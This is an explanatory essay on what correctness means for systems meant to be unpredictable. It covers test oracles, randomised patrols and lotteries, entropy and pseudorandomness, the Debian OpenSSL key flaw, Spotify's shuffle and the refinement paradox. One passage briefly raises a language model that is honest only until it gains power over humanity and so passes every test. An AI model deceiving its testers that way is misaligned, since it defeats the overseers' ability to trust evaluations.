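# What counts as correct behaviour for an AI system that is meant to be unpredictable

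## Why unpredictable systems need a different idea of correctness

Most computer programs should be predictable. A payroll program that gives a different total each time somebody runs it is broken. But some systems fail if people can predict them. A program that schedules security patrols is useless once burglars can work out the route, and nobody would enter a lottery whose winners an insider could name beforehand. Engineers usually judge software by comparing what it did with what it should have done. They need another way to judge these systems, because there is no particular thing the systems should have done.

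### Checking one output at a time

The comparison starts from a specification, a statement of what a system must, may and must not do. For a program that squares numbers, the specification is that the output equals the input times itself, and a tester who enters 7 and gets 49 can tick that case off. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call the procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a "test oracle". Formally, it is a function from a sequence of inputs and observed responses to true or false. Formal verification aims at proof where testing relies on trials. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe a verifier that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property that the system should have, and answers yes or no. With a "no" there typically comes a counterexample: a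 single run that violates the property. (A run is one complete execution of a system, from input to final output or action.)

Writing the specification is often the hard part. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes specification in machine learning as telling a system exactly what its designers want it to do. That is fairly easy when the task is to pick out photographs that contain a traffic light, and difficult when the intention has nuances that are hard to express mathematically. Unpredictability causes a different problem, because the check can fail even when the specification is short and clear.

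Suppose a programmer wants a program that returns a random digit. She runs it and gets a 9. A correct program returns 9 one time in ten, but a program that always returns 9 would have given her the same result, so she cannot tell from this output which one she has. An output of 12 or the letter q would prove the program wrong, because neither is a digit. But a single digit from 0 to 9 cannot show whether the program is random.

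Running the program for longer helps, though it never yields a counterexample in the verifier's sense. Under a sound program, a hundred 9s in a row have a probability of 10<sup>−100</sup>, but so does every other particular string of a hundred digits. The programmer will rightly throw the program away because "return 9" explains what she saw far better, but she is weighing probabilities, which statistical tests make exact. Barr and colleagues' definition allows an oracle to judge all hundred calls as one sequence. They also allow an oracle to return a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the behaviour is to be acceptable, but that does not help with a single 9, which is certainly acceptable.

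The requirement for randomness therefore has to apply to something other than the output. In *Reactive Control Improvisation*, Fremont and Seshia (2018) apply it to the system's distribution of behaviours, which is the probability that the system gives to each possible output or run. The randomness must also come from the system itself. According to *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (2022), a constraint of this kind requires random behaviour even in a deterministic environment, so a patrol whose route changes only because the traffic changes would not qualify.

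A program can give each output the right distribution and still be predictable. Suppose it picks its first digit at random and then counts upward, returning to 0 after 9: 6, 7, 8, 9, 0, 1. Considered alone, each digit has a one-in-ten chance of being a 9, but anyone who knows the rule and has seen one digit can work out the rest. The programmer presumably wanted independent draws, like throws of a ten-sided die, where earlier results don't change the probabilities of the next one, so her specification has to cover whole sequences.

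Most programs have no physical source of randomness, so they compute random-looking numbers by a fixed rule from a starting value, called the seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers. This lets programmers repeat a faulty run exactly, but it also lets anyone who has the seed predict the whole sequence. Whether a sequence is unpredictable can therefore depend on who is trying to predict it.

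### Three systems and what their designers want

A security agent guards four servers and has time to inspect one each night. An intruder who knew its choice would use one of the other three. The designer wants even an intruder who has watched for months to do no better than guess. If the four servers matter equally, the agent should choose each with probability one quarter, independently every night.

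A school gives 100 places to 1,000 applicants by lottery. There may be no opponent, but the designer still wants each applicant to have a one in ten chance, and wants nobody, including the school's staff, to be able to influence the draw.

The makers of a research system ask it for things they do not have, such as a proof of an open conjecture or a molecule that binds to a given protein. They need the system because they cannot predict the answer. But they have not asked for randomness, and a deterministic system that produced a correct proof would satisfy them.

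Scientists who write software have long faced the same difficulty as the research system. The literature review *Testing Scientific Software* (2018) found that 30% of the studies it covered reported oracle problems. These arise mainly because scientific programs either look for previously unknown answers or do calculations so complex that the correct output is hard to determine. Scientists rely on partial checks using simplified data, cases with a known analytical solution, experimental results, and professional judgment.

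### The reason decides what counts as failure

A program meant to choose at random among ten options might never pick option 7 and pick the other nine equally often. How serious this defect is depends on what the randomness is for.

Hardly anyone will mind a missing option if the options are variations on a jazz melody. *Control Improvisation* (Fremont, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) started from programs that improvise music, which need variety. Such a program need not be able to produce every possible melody, provided that no melody arises too often. The paper requires the probability of each permitted output to be at least λ and at most ρ. For music, λ can be zero. The defective program gives each of its nine melodies a probability of 1/9, so it then passes for any ρ of 1/9 or more.

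The defect matters more in fuzz testing, which runs a program on many varied inputs in the hope of triggering a bug. If only input 7 triggers the bug, the defective tester will never find it. For coverage, the engineer sets λ above zero so that every input has some chance of being tried. Fremont and Seshia give a similar reason for randomness in a robot that explores unknown ground, since it increases coverage without much memory and can reduce systematic bias in the search.

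A small positive probability of visiting each server may not be enough against an opponent, because an intruder who learns that the agent rarely visits one server will go there. A system can also be predictable even when every run is correct. Fremont and Seshia's example is a surveillance drone that must visit four locations on a 7-by-7 grid within thirty moves while avoiding a second, possibly hostile, drone. Existing tools can produce a plan that always succeeds, but the plan may send the drone along the same route whenever the other drone behaves the same way. Every flight would then satisfy the specification, but a third party who had watched one flight could predict the next.

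When the aim is faithful simulation, an even spread of choices can be a mistake. Fremont and colleagues mention home automation that mimics the occupants' habits, with randomised lighting that respects the time of day. People switch on the kitchen light less often at four in the morning than at seven in the evening, and the program should reflect that. If the occupants never do option 7, a program that never picks it is correct. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues, 2021) lists behaviour prediction, patrolling and testing among the contexts where a predictable or biased controller is undesirable. It also lists planning on idealised models, presumably because a controller that always follows the plan its model ranks highest depends entirely on that model being accurate. For the research system, whose purpose is discovery, leaving out option 7 matters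 only if the answer lay there.

### Keeping bad reasons out of a choice

The defect in the school lottery leaves applicant 7 with no chance of a place. She has a complaint, but stating it takes some work.

In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, the political scientist Peter Stone (2010) examined three standard arguments for deciding by lot, from indeterminacy (the reasons do not settle the matter), from fairness and from incentives. He concluded that all three rest on what he calls the sanitizing effect: a lottery decides without using any reasons, so it keeps out the bad ones. With school places, bad reasons might include a donation, a surname or a relative in the admissions office. The Irish Times' *Unthinkable* column, which asked whether colleges should award places by lottery, reported his view that a lottery is preferable to distributing goods for "bad reasons". But a lottery also excludes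 good reasons, such as need or merit. According to a review of his book *The Luck of the Draw* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Stone therefore considers a lottery proper when the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good ones.

The reviewer objects that Stone seems to treat two requirements as one: that nobody favours one claimant over an equally strong one, and that every claimant has the same probability of winning. Matt Cavanagh, whom the reviewer cites, argued that a lottery can meet one requirement without the other, and that lotteries are just only because they prevent partiality. Other philosophers dispute this. The distinction matters in practice to whoever writes the specification, and it came before a court in 2011.

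The United States grants 50,000 "diversity visas" a year to people from countries with low immigration to the US. By law, they must be issued "strictly in a random order". The State Department's procedure was to number the entries, have a computer shuffle them, and select from the top. For the 2012 lottery it used a new program that, as the D.C. Circuit put it in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), "didn't randomize." The program selected entries roughly in the order they had arrived, and 98% of the winners had applied in the first two days of the thirty-day entry period.

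Each winner had applied in time and could have won a proper draw, but the fault lay in their application dates taken together. An applicant from Ukraine pointed it out on a message board the day after the results appeared. The Department voided the lottery and announced a new one. Some 22,000 people had already read that they had won, and lawyers suing on their behalf argued that the first selection was random because a computer error had picked them without purpose and nobody had known it would happen.

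The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument in *Smirnov v. Clinton*. It held that the statute required a random process, not just a result that could later be described as random. The Department's own expert had defined a random sequence as one generated as if by independent draws from a well-mixed vessel that holds each number once. The court read "strictly random" to mean that every member of the population has an equal chance of selection, and most applicants had had no chance.

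If preventing partiality were all that mattered, the winners would have had a better case, since no official had favoured anybody. They lost because applicants had not had equal chances. In *Good reasons for losers*, Spiekermann (2022) requires more than impartiality or equal chances. A loser should also be able to hear, truthfully, that the result could easily have been different and that she could have won. The Department could hardly have said that truthfully to someone who applied in the third week.

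### Unpredictability that nobody asked for

In their argument, the winners confused surprise with randomness. A bug can surprise everyone and still follow a rigid rule, as this one did. The visa results did have some real scatter, since 2% of the winners had applied later, but it came from the way the database filled gaps on its hard drives, and nobody had chosen those odds.

An opaque model can be unpredictable in the same unwelcome sense. An opinion article in Scientific American points out that tests of a language model cover a tiny subset of the situations it could face, so a model that tells the truth and a model that tells the truth only until it gains power over humanity would look alike in every test so far. The article also claims to prove that no extrapolation from safe tests can be reliable, but the weaker claim about test coverage is enough to distinguish an opaque model from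 the security agent. The agent's designer can state the probabilities she wants, whereas people find an opaque model unpredictable because they don't know enough about it.

Then there is noise. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally put each question to a language model at least thirty times, with a different seed each time, and split the error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

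Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, such as a tendency to pick the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. On every task and with every 2025 frontier model tested, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the model reasoned. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy. When asked repeatedly about its own disconnection, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time, although a developer would surely want a consistent answer.

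This measure needs a target, as Hägele and colleagues say, and it counts every departure from the target as error. If we apply it to the security agent with "server 3" as the right answer, the agent is wrong on three nights in four, and on a squared-error version of the measure exactly half of its error is variance. Yet the agent is doing what its designer asked. We can tell whether scatter is a defect or the intended behaviour of a system only from its specification.

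### Intending an act, a distribution or a result

A manager who orders the security agent to inspect server 3 tonight intends a specific act, and she can check the log to see whether the agent complied. If she tells it to give each server one chance in four, she intends a probability distribution and has no intention about whether it inspects server 3 tonight. She can then use one night's log only to check for breaches of the hard limits, the conditions that every run must meet, such as inspecting exactly one server and never shutting any of them down. To learn about the odds, she has to examine the mechanism that makes the choice or collect logs from many nights.

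The makers of the research system want it to find a correct proof, but they have no view on which proof it should find or how likely each one should be. They need a way to recognise a correct proof, which lets them pass or fail a single output, even one that surprises them. Seshia and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI systems generally. It may not be possible to write a formal specification for a learned component, such as one that distinguishes humans from other objects on the road, so they say engineers should specify what the whole system must achieve. For example, the car must keep a minimum distance from any object, regardless of how it works internally.

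That advice does little for a lottery. Any list of a hundred eligible winners is as good as any other, and every list leaves nine hundred people without a place. The philosopher John Broome, discussed in the review of Stone's book, made the point with two equally deserving patients and one kidney. A draw between them is fair, but some unfairness remains whoever wins. The school intends the distribution itself, and nobody can tell from the outcome whether the draw was fair.

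The security agent is harder to classify, because its designer wants the distribution in order to reduce successful break-ins. Suppose the agent inspects server 3 one night while the intruder is attacking server 2. The result is bad, but the distribution may have been perfect, because when the agent inspects one of four servers, an intruder who can only guess still succeeds three times in four. If the designer treats that night as a malfunction and makes the agent inspect whichever server was last broken into, the intruder can predict where it will go.

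## Unpredictable to whom, about what, and by how much

An instruction to "be unpredictable" leaves out most of what an engineer needs to know. The security agent that inspects one of four servers each night has to be unpredictable only to the intruder. Its manager may want to know tonight's choice in advance, so that nobody takes the same server down for repairs. The agent can start at the same hour every night, and the intruder can know that each server gets about 91 inspections a year, as long as he cannot tell which server it will inspect that night. The choice needs to stay secret only until the inspection starts. The agent could publish its log every morning, since each night's draw is independent of the others.

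A complete demand therefore specifies the observer, what he must be unable to predict, how often he may guess right, and how long that limit must hold. For the security agent, the demand might be that until tonight's inspection starts, an intruder who has read the program's code and all its past logs, but cannot see its source of randomness, must have at most a one in four chance of naming the server. For the school lottery, the observers include the staff who run the program, and the secrecy ends with the draw, after which everyone should be able to check the result.

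### A definition that includes the predictor

The philosopher Antony Eagle (2005) built most of these conditions into a definition in *Randomness is Unpredictability*. On his account, a predictor starts from the current state of a system, as far as they can discern it, and uses a theory of how the system behaves to give a probability for each state it could be in after a given time. The predictor's abilities matter because their instruments can tell only some states apart and they may not live long enough to finish the calculation.

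An event is unpredictable for him if his best available prediction gives it a probability below 1. Eagle reserves the word "random" for the extreme case, in which the evidence does not help at all:

P(event | theory and current evidence) = P(event | theory)

A biased coin can meet this condition. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, an observer who knows the bias gives heads a probability of 0.7 both before and after seeing the last hundred tosses. But he can bet on heads and win seven times in ten, so a designer who wants guessers to fail must also specify how unpredictable the system must be. Whether the weather is random in Eagle's sense depends on how far ahead the date is. Tomorrow's weather is not, because fine days tend to follow fine days, but the weather on a distant enough date may be.

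One of Eagle's examples is an experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher imagined, in which a woman claims she can taste whether the milk went in before the tea. The experimenters give her eight cups in shuffled order, four of them with the milk first. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so someone who guesses has a one in 70 chance of getting them all right. The order has to be random to the woman, but the experimenters must know it to mark her answers.

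Tim Williamson, another philosopher, suggested a harder case to Eagle, in which a weak chess player cannot foresee a much stronger opponent's moves. Eagle says the moves are not random to the weak player, because he knows that his opponent is planning and can often make sense of her moves afterwards. The opponent also belongs to the same community and can predict her own play. For Eagle, the relevant predictor is a community with certain abilities, and the relevant theory is the best one that such a community could use, even if nobody has found it yet. By that standard, the faulty visa lottery was not random even while nobody knew about the bug, because an entry's date largely determined whether it was selected.

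Eagle sees little use for a notion of what is unpredictable to one individual. A designer needs that notion, because an intruder is an individual with particular knowledge. But the designer would be unwise to rely on the intruder not discovering a rule. Cryptographers usually assume that an opponent knows everything about a method except the key.

### Randomness without an observer

Many philosophers would object that Eagle is describing something other than randomness. They would say that whether a coin toss is random depends on the coin, and that it would be just as random if nobody were there to predict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Chance versus Randomness* discusses one such view, the "Commonplace Thesis" that something is random if and only if it happens by chance, meaning physical probability. A related view equates randomness with indeterminism, so that a process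 is random when the same state of the world could lead to different outcomes.

Other accounts concern the sequence that a process has produced. In the approach going back to Kolmogorov, Chaitin and Solomonoff, a string is random if no program much shorter than the string can print it. A string of a million 9s is not random, because a one-line program can print it. Most strings are random by this definition, since only about one in a million strings of 1,000 bits can be shortened by 20 bits.

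Eagle replies that biologists call the mating of some corals random because ocean currents mix the eggs and sperm, and that they can do so without waiting for physicists to settle whether the world is deterministic. A random process will occasionally produce an orderly sequence. A heavily biased coin produces strings that a program can compress, although nobody can predict the next toss any better than the bias allows. No algorithm can decide, for every string, whether a program shorter than the string can produce it.

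A specification for the security agent has to name an observer, whoever is right about the word "random". In 1955 the RAND Corporation published *A Million Random Digits*, which its staff had generated with an electronic device. The digits came from a physical process, and presumably no short program prints them, so they count as random on both accounts that leave out the observer. But if the security agent took its choices from the book line by line, an intruder with a copy could work out which page the agent had reached and read off its later choices.

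The objection is stronger for the school lottery. If an official chooses a hundred names himself and seals them in an envelope, no applicant can predict the winners, but nobody would call it a draw. As in the visa case, the specification must also cover the process.

### Counting in bits

The amount of unpredictability is usually given in bits, but two different measures use that unit. Shannon entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, averages over all the possible values, where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of value i:

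H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log₂ p<sub>i</sub>

Min-entropy looks only at the most likely value:

H<sub>min</sub> = −log₂ (largest p<sub>i</sub>)

When all the values are equally likely, the two measures agree. A random choice among four equally likely servers gives 2 bits on both, and one among Fisher's 70 arrangements of teacups gives about 6.1. When some values are more likely than others, the measures can differ greatly.

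Imagine a program that is supposed to produce a secret key. Half the time it fails and returns the same default value. The other half of the time it picks evenly among 2<sup>128</sup> other values, so that each of these has a probability of 2<sup>−129</sup>. Then:

Shannon entropy = ½ × 1 + ½ × 129 = 65 bits

Min-entropy = −log₂ ½ = 1 bit

Shannon entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the value, if they are asked in the best order. Here the best first question is whether the value is the default. Half the time the answer is yes, and otherwise it takes 128 more questions, so the average is 65. But an attacker who simply tries the default value gets in half the time. An engineer who read "65 bits" as a measure of safety would have put the attacker's chance of success at one in 2<sup>65</sup>, or about one in 37 billion billion.

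The same thing happens on a small scale with a careless patrol. If the agent inspects server 1 on half of all nights and each of the other three on a sixth, Shannon entropy drops only from 2 bits to about 1.8. Min-entropy drops from 2 bits to 1, because someone who guesses "server 1" is right half the time, up from a quarter when the agent chose all four servers equally often.

With m bits of min-entropy, an attacker who makes k guesses succeeds with a probability of at most k × 2<sup>−m</sup>. The actual probability can be much lower. A fair coin and the faulty key program both have 1 bit of min-entropy, but two guesses always find the result of a coin toss, while a second guess at the key barely improves the chance of success. A careful specification therefore includes the number of guesses allowed.

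Both measures must use the observer's probabilities, given everything he has seen. If the intruder notices lights going on in the building that houses servers 1 and 2, his uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1. Anonymity researchers call this loss "leakage". According to Andrés's 2011 thesis, *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems*, anonymity protocols always leak some information in practice. The thesis therefore develops ways to compute how much a protocol leaks and proposes several definitions of anonymity that vary with the attacker's power.

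### Deterministic and still unpredictable

Suppose the security agent makes its choices with a program that computes a long string of bits from a short seed. Because the program is deterministic, even a million bits computed from a 128-bit seed contain at most 128 bits of entropy. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every seed until one reproduced the bits he had already seen, and then compute the rest. No real observer can try 2<sup>128</sup> seeds, so whether he can predict the agent's choices in practice depends on whether he has a faster method.

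In the early 1980s Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali turned this question into a definition, the next-bit test. The observer knows the generator's code but not its seed, and he sees the first i bits of its output. He then has to predict bit i + 1. The generator passes if, for every position i and every efficient prediction method,

P(correct prediction) ≤ ½ + ε

where ε is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the seed gets longer. "Efficient" means that the method's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the seed. The digit program that counts upward from a random start fails a version of this test for digits.

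An observer could try to distinguish a generator's output from coin flips by predicting the next bit, counting the ones, looking for repeated blocks, or running some test that nobody has thought of yet. Andrew Yao proved that a generator that passes the next-bit test passes every efficient statistical test. To see why, suppose that one such test could tell L bits of the generator's output from L coin flips, returning "generator" more often for the generator's output than for the coin flips by a margin of δ.

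1. Make a series of mixed strings. The first consists entirely of coin flips. In the next, the generator supplies the first bit and coin flips supply the rest, and so on until the whole string comes from the generator.
2. Between the two ends of the series, the test's rate of reporting "generator" rises by δ in L steps. At least one step must therefore account for a rise of δ/L or more. The strings on either side of that step differ only in where one bit came from.
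3. To predict that bit, take the generator's bits before it, guess the bit by tossing a coin, fill the remaining places with coin flips and run the test. If the test reports "generator", keep the guess. If not, reverse it.

This method is right with probability at least ½ + δ/L. If δ were large enough to matter, the generator would have failed the next-bit test.

Output that passes in this sense is called "pseudorandom". Eagle mentions a closely related definition, which counts a string as random when no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish it from a truly random one. However, nobody has proved that any pseudorandom generator exists. Blum and Micali had to assume that the discrete logarithm, a problem in number theory, is hard, and modern generators rest on comparable assumptions.

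Anyone who has the seed can predict everything the same generator will produce. A school can therefore publish its seed after the draw so that parents can repeat the calculation. But all the unpredictability has to come from the seed, so an observer who can guess it can predict the output, however good the rest of the program is.

### The Debian keys

Between 2006 and 2008, many Linux machines ran a random number generator whose seed contained almost no randomness. The fault was in the version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that came with Debian, a free operating system based on Linux. Servers used OpenSSL to make pairs of keys. A server publishes one key and keeps the other private, and anyone who works out the private key can impersonate the server.

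*Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008) reports that in April 2006 a Debian user ran into a problem with Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Valgrind flagged places where OpenSSL's random number generator read memory before anything had been stored there. This is usually a mistake, and the warnings got in the way of programmers looking for bugs in their own software.

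Debian's maintainer traced the warnings to two identical lines of code and asked on an OpenSSL mailing list about removing them. A member of the OpenSSL team replied, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." *Security Flaws in Free Software* (2008), a blog post on the affair, suggests that the team member may have thought the question was only about a debugging version, not one that would end up on millions of machines. The maintainer disabled both lines.

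The lines looked the same but did different jobs, as the Debian Wiki explains. One was in the function that outputs random numbers, where it mixed in whatever the memory happened to contain. OpenSSL did not depend on this, and removing the line was harmless. The other was in the function that feeds seed material into the generator. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) reports that without this line, the generator used the number of bytes of seed material it received but ignored their contents.

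Only the process ID still varied, a number from 1 to 32,767 on these systems that the operating system gives to each running program. The generator could therefore produce 32,767 streams of numbers on a given type of machine, or 98,301 across the three types that the Debian Wiki distinguishes. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) gives a total of 294,912 keys for each key size, citing Yilek and colleagues. The higher figure probably allows for small differences in how programs called the generator, which also affected the output, but it is still only about 18 bits. An attacker could compute every possible key pair in advance, which took hours to days, and then look up any server's public key in the list to find the private one.

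Debian uploaded the first faulty version on 17 September 2006. Luciano Bello discovered the flaw, and Debian announced it on 13 May 2008. In the advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, Weimer (2008) told users to replace every key that the faulty versions had generated. He also told them to give up any DSA key they had used on an affected machine, even if it was generated elsewhere, because each DSA signature depends on a fresh secret number.

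For twenty months the software had passed its ordinary checks. The keys had the right format and length, and they encrypted, decrypted and signed correctly. A tester who generated a hundred keys would have seen a hundred different keys, because each run of the program received a new process ID. The function that mixed the generator's contents still worked, so a long stream from a single process would probably have passed statistical tests too. Valgrind even gave fewer warnings than before. A tester could have exposed the fault by fixing the process ID and comparing the outputs from two different seeds, but only if she already suspected that the seed was being lost.

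The fault became visible when someone compared machines. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is a system administrator's account of setting up virtual servers in 2007 with an automatic script. Over half of the servers had exactly the same key, and smaller groups shared other keys. The script made each server start the same programs in the same order, so the key generator usually received the same process ID. An attacker who guessed the most common key for one of these servers would have been right more than half the time, so the keys had less than 1 bit of min-entropy.

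The administrator could not reproduce the problem, because looking around the system first or downloading the script by hand started extra programs. That changed the process ID, so every attempt to investigate produced a different key. The administrator replaced the duplicate keys and did not understand what had happened until Debian's announcement a year later.

The damage from the fault depended on which number an attacker needed to predict. When a browser opens a secure connection, it exchanges several random numbers with the server. Yilek and colleagues point out that some of these are sent unencrypted and need only be different each time, so predicting them gains an attacker little. The secret from which both sides derive their encryption keys must be unpredictable, but in the most common arrangement the browser generated it, so a server running the faulty library could still have secure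 connections of that kind if its private key had come from a machine without the fault.

Predictability also depended on what the attacker had observed. A busy web server drew new numbers for each connection, and the pattern of draws varied with what each visitor's browser requested. An attacker who had not seen all the traffic since the server started soon lost track of the generator's state.

Installing the corrected software did not repair the keys that the old version had made. Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers every day and found 751 with weak keys. Of the servers that were vulnerable four days after the announcement, 30% were still vulnerable almost six months later. The organisations that vouch for servers' identities kept issuing certificates for weak keys long after the announcement. Heninger cites a 2013 scan that still found the keys on 31,111 machines.

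### When listeners thought random was broken

The Debian generator's output looked random but was easy to predict. By contrast, listeners complained that Spotify's music shuffle was not random, although it was.

Spotify's *How to shuffle songs?* (2014) recounts that the company had used the Fisher–Yates shuffle since its launch. This standard method makes every order of a playlist equally likely. Some users objected to hearing the same artist two or three times close together, and asked why the shuffling wasn't random. But a uniformly random shuffle often does this. If a playlist has four songs by each of five artists, every song after the first has a 3/19 chance of being by the same artist as the song before it. There are 19 such songs, so a shuffled playlist has an average of three back-to-back repeats of an artist.

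Spotify attributed the complaints to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin that has landed heads several times is now due to land tails. That may explain why users called the shuffle "not random", but their preference need not have been a mistake, since a person can understand probability and still not want to hear the same band three times in a row.

The company changed the shuffle to suit them. The new method spread each artist's songs along the playlist, so four songs by The White Stripes would appear about a quarter of the playlist apart. The gaps varied at random between roughly 20% and 30% of the playlist to make the order look less regular. A random offset kept the artists' first songs from all landing at the beginning, and the method also shuffled each artist's songs among themselves.

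This made the music more predictable. After a song by The White Stripes, a listener who knew the method could be fairly confident that the next song would be by somebody else. Such a prediction harms nobody. The observer who mattered was an ordinary listener, and Spotify wanted the order to seem random to this person. Only listeners could tell the company whether it did.

By 2025 Spotify had gone back to plain randomness and then moved away from it again. Spotify's *Shuffle* (2025) states that the app's shuffle had been random for the previous five years, and that users still found it repetitive. The new default for paying customers, called Fewer Repeats, generates several random orders and scores each for freshness. An order loses points if songs the listener has played recently come early in it. The app then plays the highest-scoring order.

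Spotify describes this as choosing the freshest order without "changing the math behind randomness". Each candidate is random, but the chosen order has a different distribution. If the app compares two orders, it plays one from the staler half of all possible orders only when both candidates come from that half, which happens a quarter of the time. With ten candidates, it happens about once in a thousand times. Someone who knows what a listener played yesterday can therefore make a reasonable guess at which songs will come late today.

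Customers who prefer the old behaviour can choose Standard Shuffle, which uses a common generator called the Mersenne Twister. Spotify calls the resulting order "completely unpredictable", which is true enough for a listener. But the Mersenne Twister was not designed for secrecy, and an observer who sees 624 consecutive full outputs of its usual version can compute all the later ones. It would therefore fail the next-bit test and is unsuitable for generating keys.

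Spotify's remedy would also be a mistake for the security agent. Its manager might see server 3 in the log three nights running and report a fault, although any three consecutive nights have a 1 in 16 chance of showing the same server. If the designer then banned inspecting the same server twice in a row, the log would look more random to the manager, but the intruder would know every evening that last night's server was safe to attack.

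## The difference between being allowed to vary and being required to vary

Suppose the security agent's designer specifies only that it must inspect one of the four servers each night. A developer could then build an agent that always inspects server 3, because the specification only permits variation, which means that several behaviours are acceptable and it does not matter which occurs. The designer presumably wanted required variation, where the choice must vary between nights according to stated probabilities. On any single night, the same four actions are acceptable under both. But the standard way of turning a specification into a program treats the choice as open in both cases, so a developer can lose required variation without making a mistake that a proof would catch.

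### How a developer settles open choices

A formal specification describes a family of possible implementations, as Jaeger and Hardin explain in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009). Computer scientists use the term refinement for choosing one of them while checking that it complies. If the specification is to sort a list, any sorting algorithm will do. Another of Jaeger and Hardin's examples is a system that stores numbers and reports the largest. In the specification, the system keeps the whole set, but the implementation keeps only the largest number so far. Users can't tell the difference, so the implementation is correct.

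Cock (2012), in *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL*, states the test in terms of runs. An implementation refines a specification if every run of the implementation is one that the specification permits:

runs(implementation) ⊆ runs(specification)

The implementation usually has fewer runs than the specification permits, because the developer has settled choices that the specification left open. This works very well for hard limits. If no permitted run shuts down a server, no run of the implementation does either, so an engineer can prove the limit holds by checking a short specification instead of thousands of lines of code.

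### A leak that breaks no rule

Cock works through the standard counterexample. A program holds a secret bit and prints another bit. According to its specification it may print 0 or 1, whatever the secret is, so there are four permitted runs:

- the secret is 0 and the program prints 0
- the secret is 0 and the program prints 1
- the secret is 1 and the program prints 0
- the secret is 1 and the program prints 1

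The secret looks safe because an observer who sees a 1 can match it with either value. Then a developer writes a program that prints the secret bit. Its only two runs, secret 0 with output 0 and secret 1 with output 1, are both on the list. The program is therefore a correct refinement, and anyone who knows how it works can read off the secret. Cock points out that a program that always printed the opposite bit would leak just as much.

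Neither of the two runs is incorrect on its own. If the secret is 1 and the program prints 1, a program that tossed a fair coin would also print 1 half the time. The output reveals the secret because the other two runs, in which they differ, can no longer happen.

A program can leak more than one bit if it is called repeatedly. Jaeger and Hardin imagine a malicious developer who has to implement an operation that returns either true or false. He stores a private key as a whole number. Each call returns true if the number is even and false if it is odd, then halves the number and drops any remainder. The calls reveal the key one binary digit at a time, and the developer can supply a machine-checked proof that his program meets its specification.

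Their other example is a login system that lists the existing accounts in any order. The malicious version compares the administrator's password with a guess the developer controls. It returns the list in ascending order if the password comes before the guess, and in descending order otherwise. Each call can halve the range of possible passwords, so forty calls could find one among a trillion.

*Formal Approaches to Information Hiding* (Alvim, 2011) cites a 1989 paper by Jacob, which showed that a correct refinement need not preserve the security properties of its specification, a problem now known as the "refinement paradox". Jaeger and Hardin think the name may overstate the problem. They argue that refinement compares the externally visible behaviour of systems, while confidentiality concerns how a system produces its results. They add that refinement preserves the properties a specification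 describes, and was never meant to preserve properties of the specification itself.

The second reason is more convincing. Someone who saw both bits over several runs would soon notice that they always matched, without looking inside the program. But the specification never ruled out a constant match, so Cock concludes that the original specification was already insecure, because a program that "might" print 0 or 1 might print the secret. If the designer meant that the program should toss a coin, she wrote the wrong specification, and she could not have expressed the right one as a list of permitted runs.

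### Properties of one run and properties of many

The computer scientists Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced a vocabulary for this difference. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's runs belong to the set. (Formal texts call a run a "trace".) "The program prints 0 or 1" is a trace property, and so is every hard limit. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs. To satisfy it, the system's runs, taken together, must form one of those sets:

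trace property P: runs(system) ⊆ P

hyperproperty H: runs(system) ∈ H

"Whatever the program prints, the secret could have been either bit" is a hyperproperty. The set of all four runs satisfies it, and so does the set of two runs in which the program prints 0 for both secrets. The set of two runs in which the printed bit equals the secret violates it, even though both runs also belong to the set of four.

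Refinement always preserves trace properties, because removing runs from a set cannot introduce an unacceptable one. It also preserves some hyperproperties, such as the requirement that any two runs look the same to an observer, because the runs that remain will still look the same. But refinement can break a property that makes one run acceptable only if certain other runs are also possible. Kammüller (2024), in *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, gives noninterference as an example. Noninterference means, roughly, that secret information makes no difference to what an observer can see. In his version, whenever two states look alike to the observer, each step from one must have a matching continuation from the other, and a developer may remove that continuation.

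Required variation has the same weakness. The agent's choice to inspect server 3 on a given night is acceptable only if it could have inspected server 1, 2 or 4 instead, but refinement allows a developer to remove those possibilities.

The complete set of possible runs does not show how likely each run is. An agent that inspects server 1 on 97% of nights and each of the others on 1% has the same possible runs as one that chooses evenly. A specification that requires variation must therefore attach a probability to each run. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues, 2025) takes this view of randomised programs in general, calling correctness "a property of the distribution of outcomes".

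Many specification languages for ordinary software cannot express such a demand. The Java Modeling Language, for example, mainly describes what must be true before and after each call to a piece of code. For the school lottery, such a specification could require the program to return a list with every applicant on it exactly once. A well-known faulty shuffle, which goes through the list and swaps each name with one from a random position anywhere in the list, would meet that requirement but make the lottery unfair. With three applicants, every order is possible, but the orders cannot all be equally likely, because there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely sequences of swaps and six orders, and 27 is not divisible by six. If the three are competing for one place, the applicant originally listed second has a 10/27 chance of getting it and the one listed third has only 8/27.

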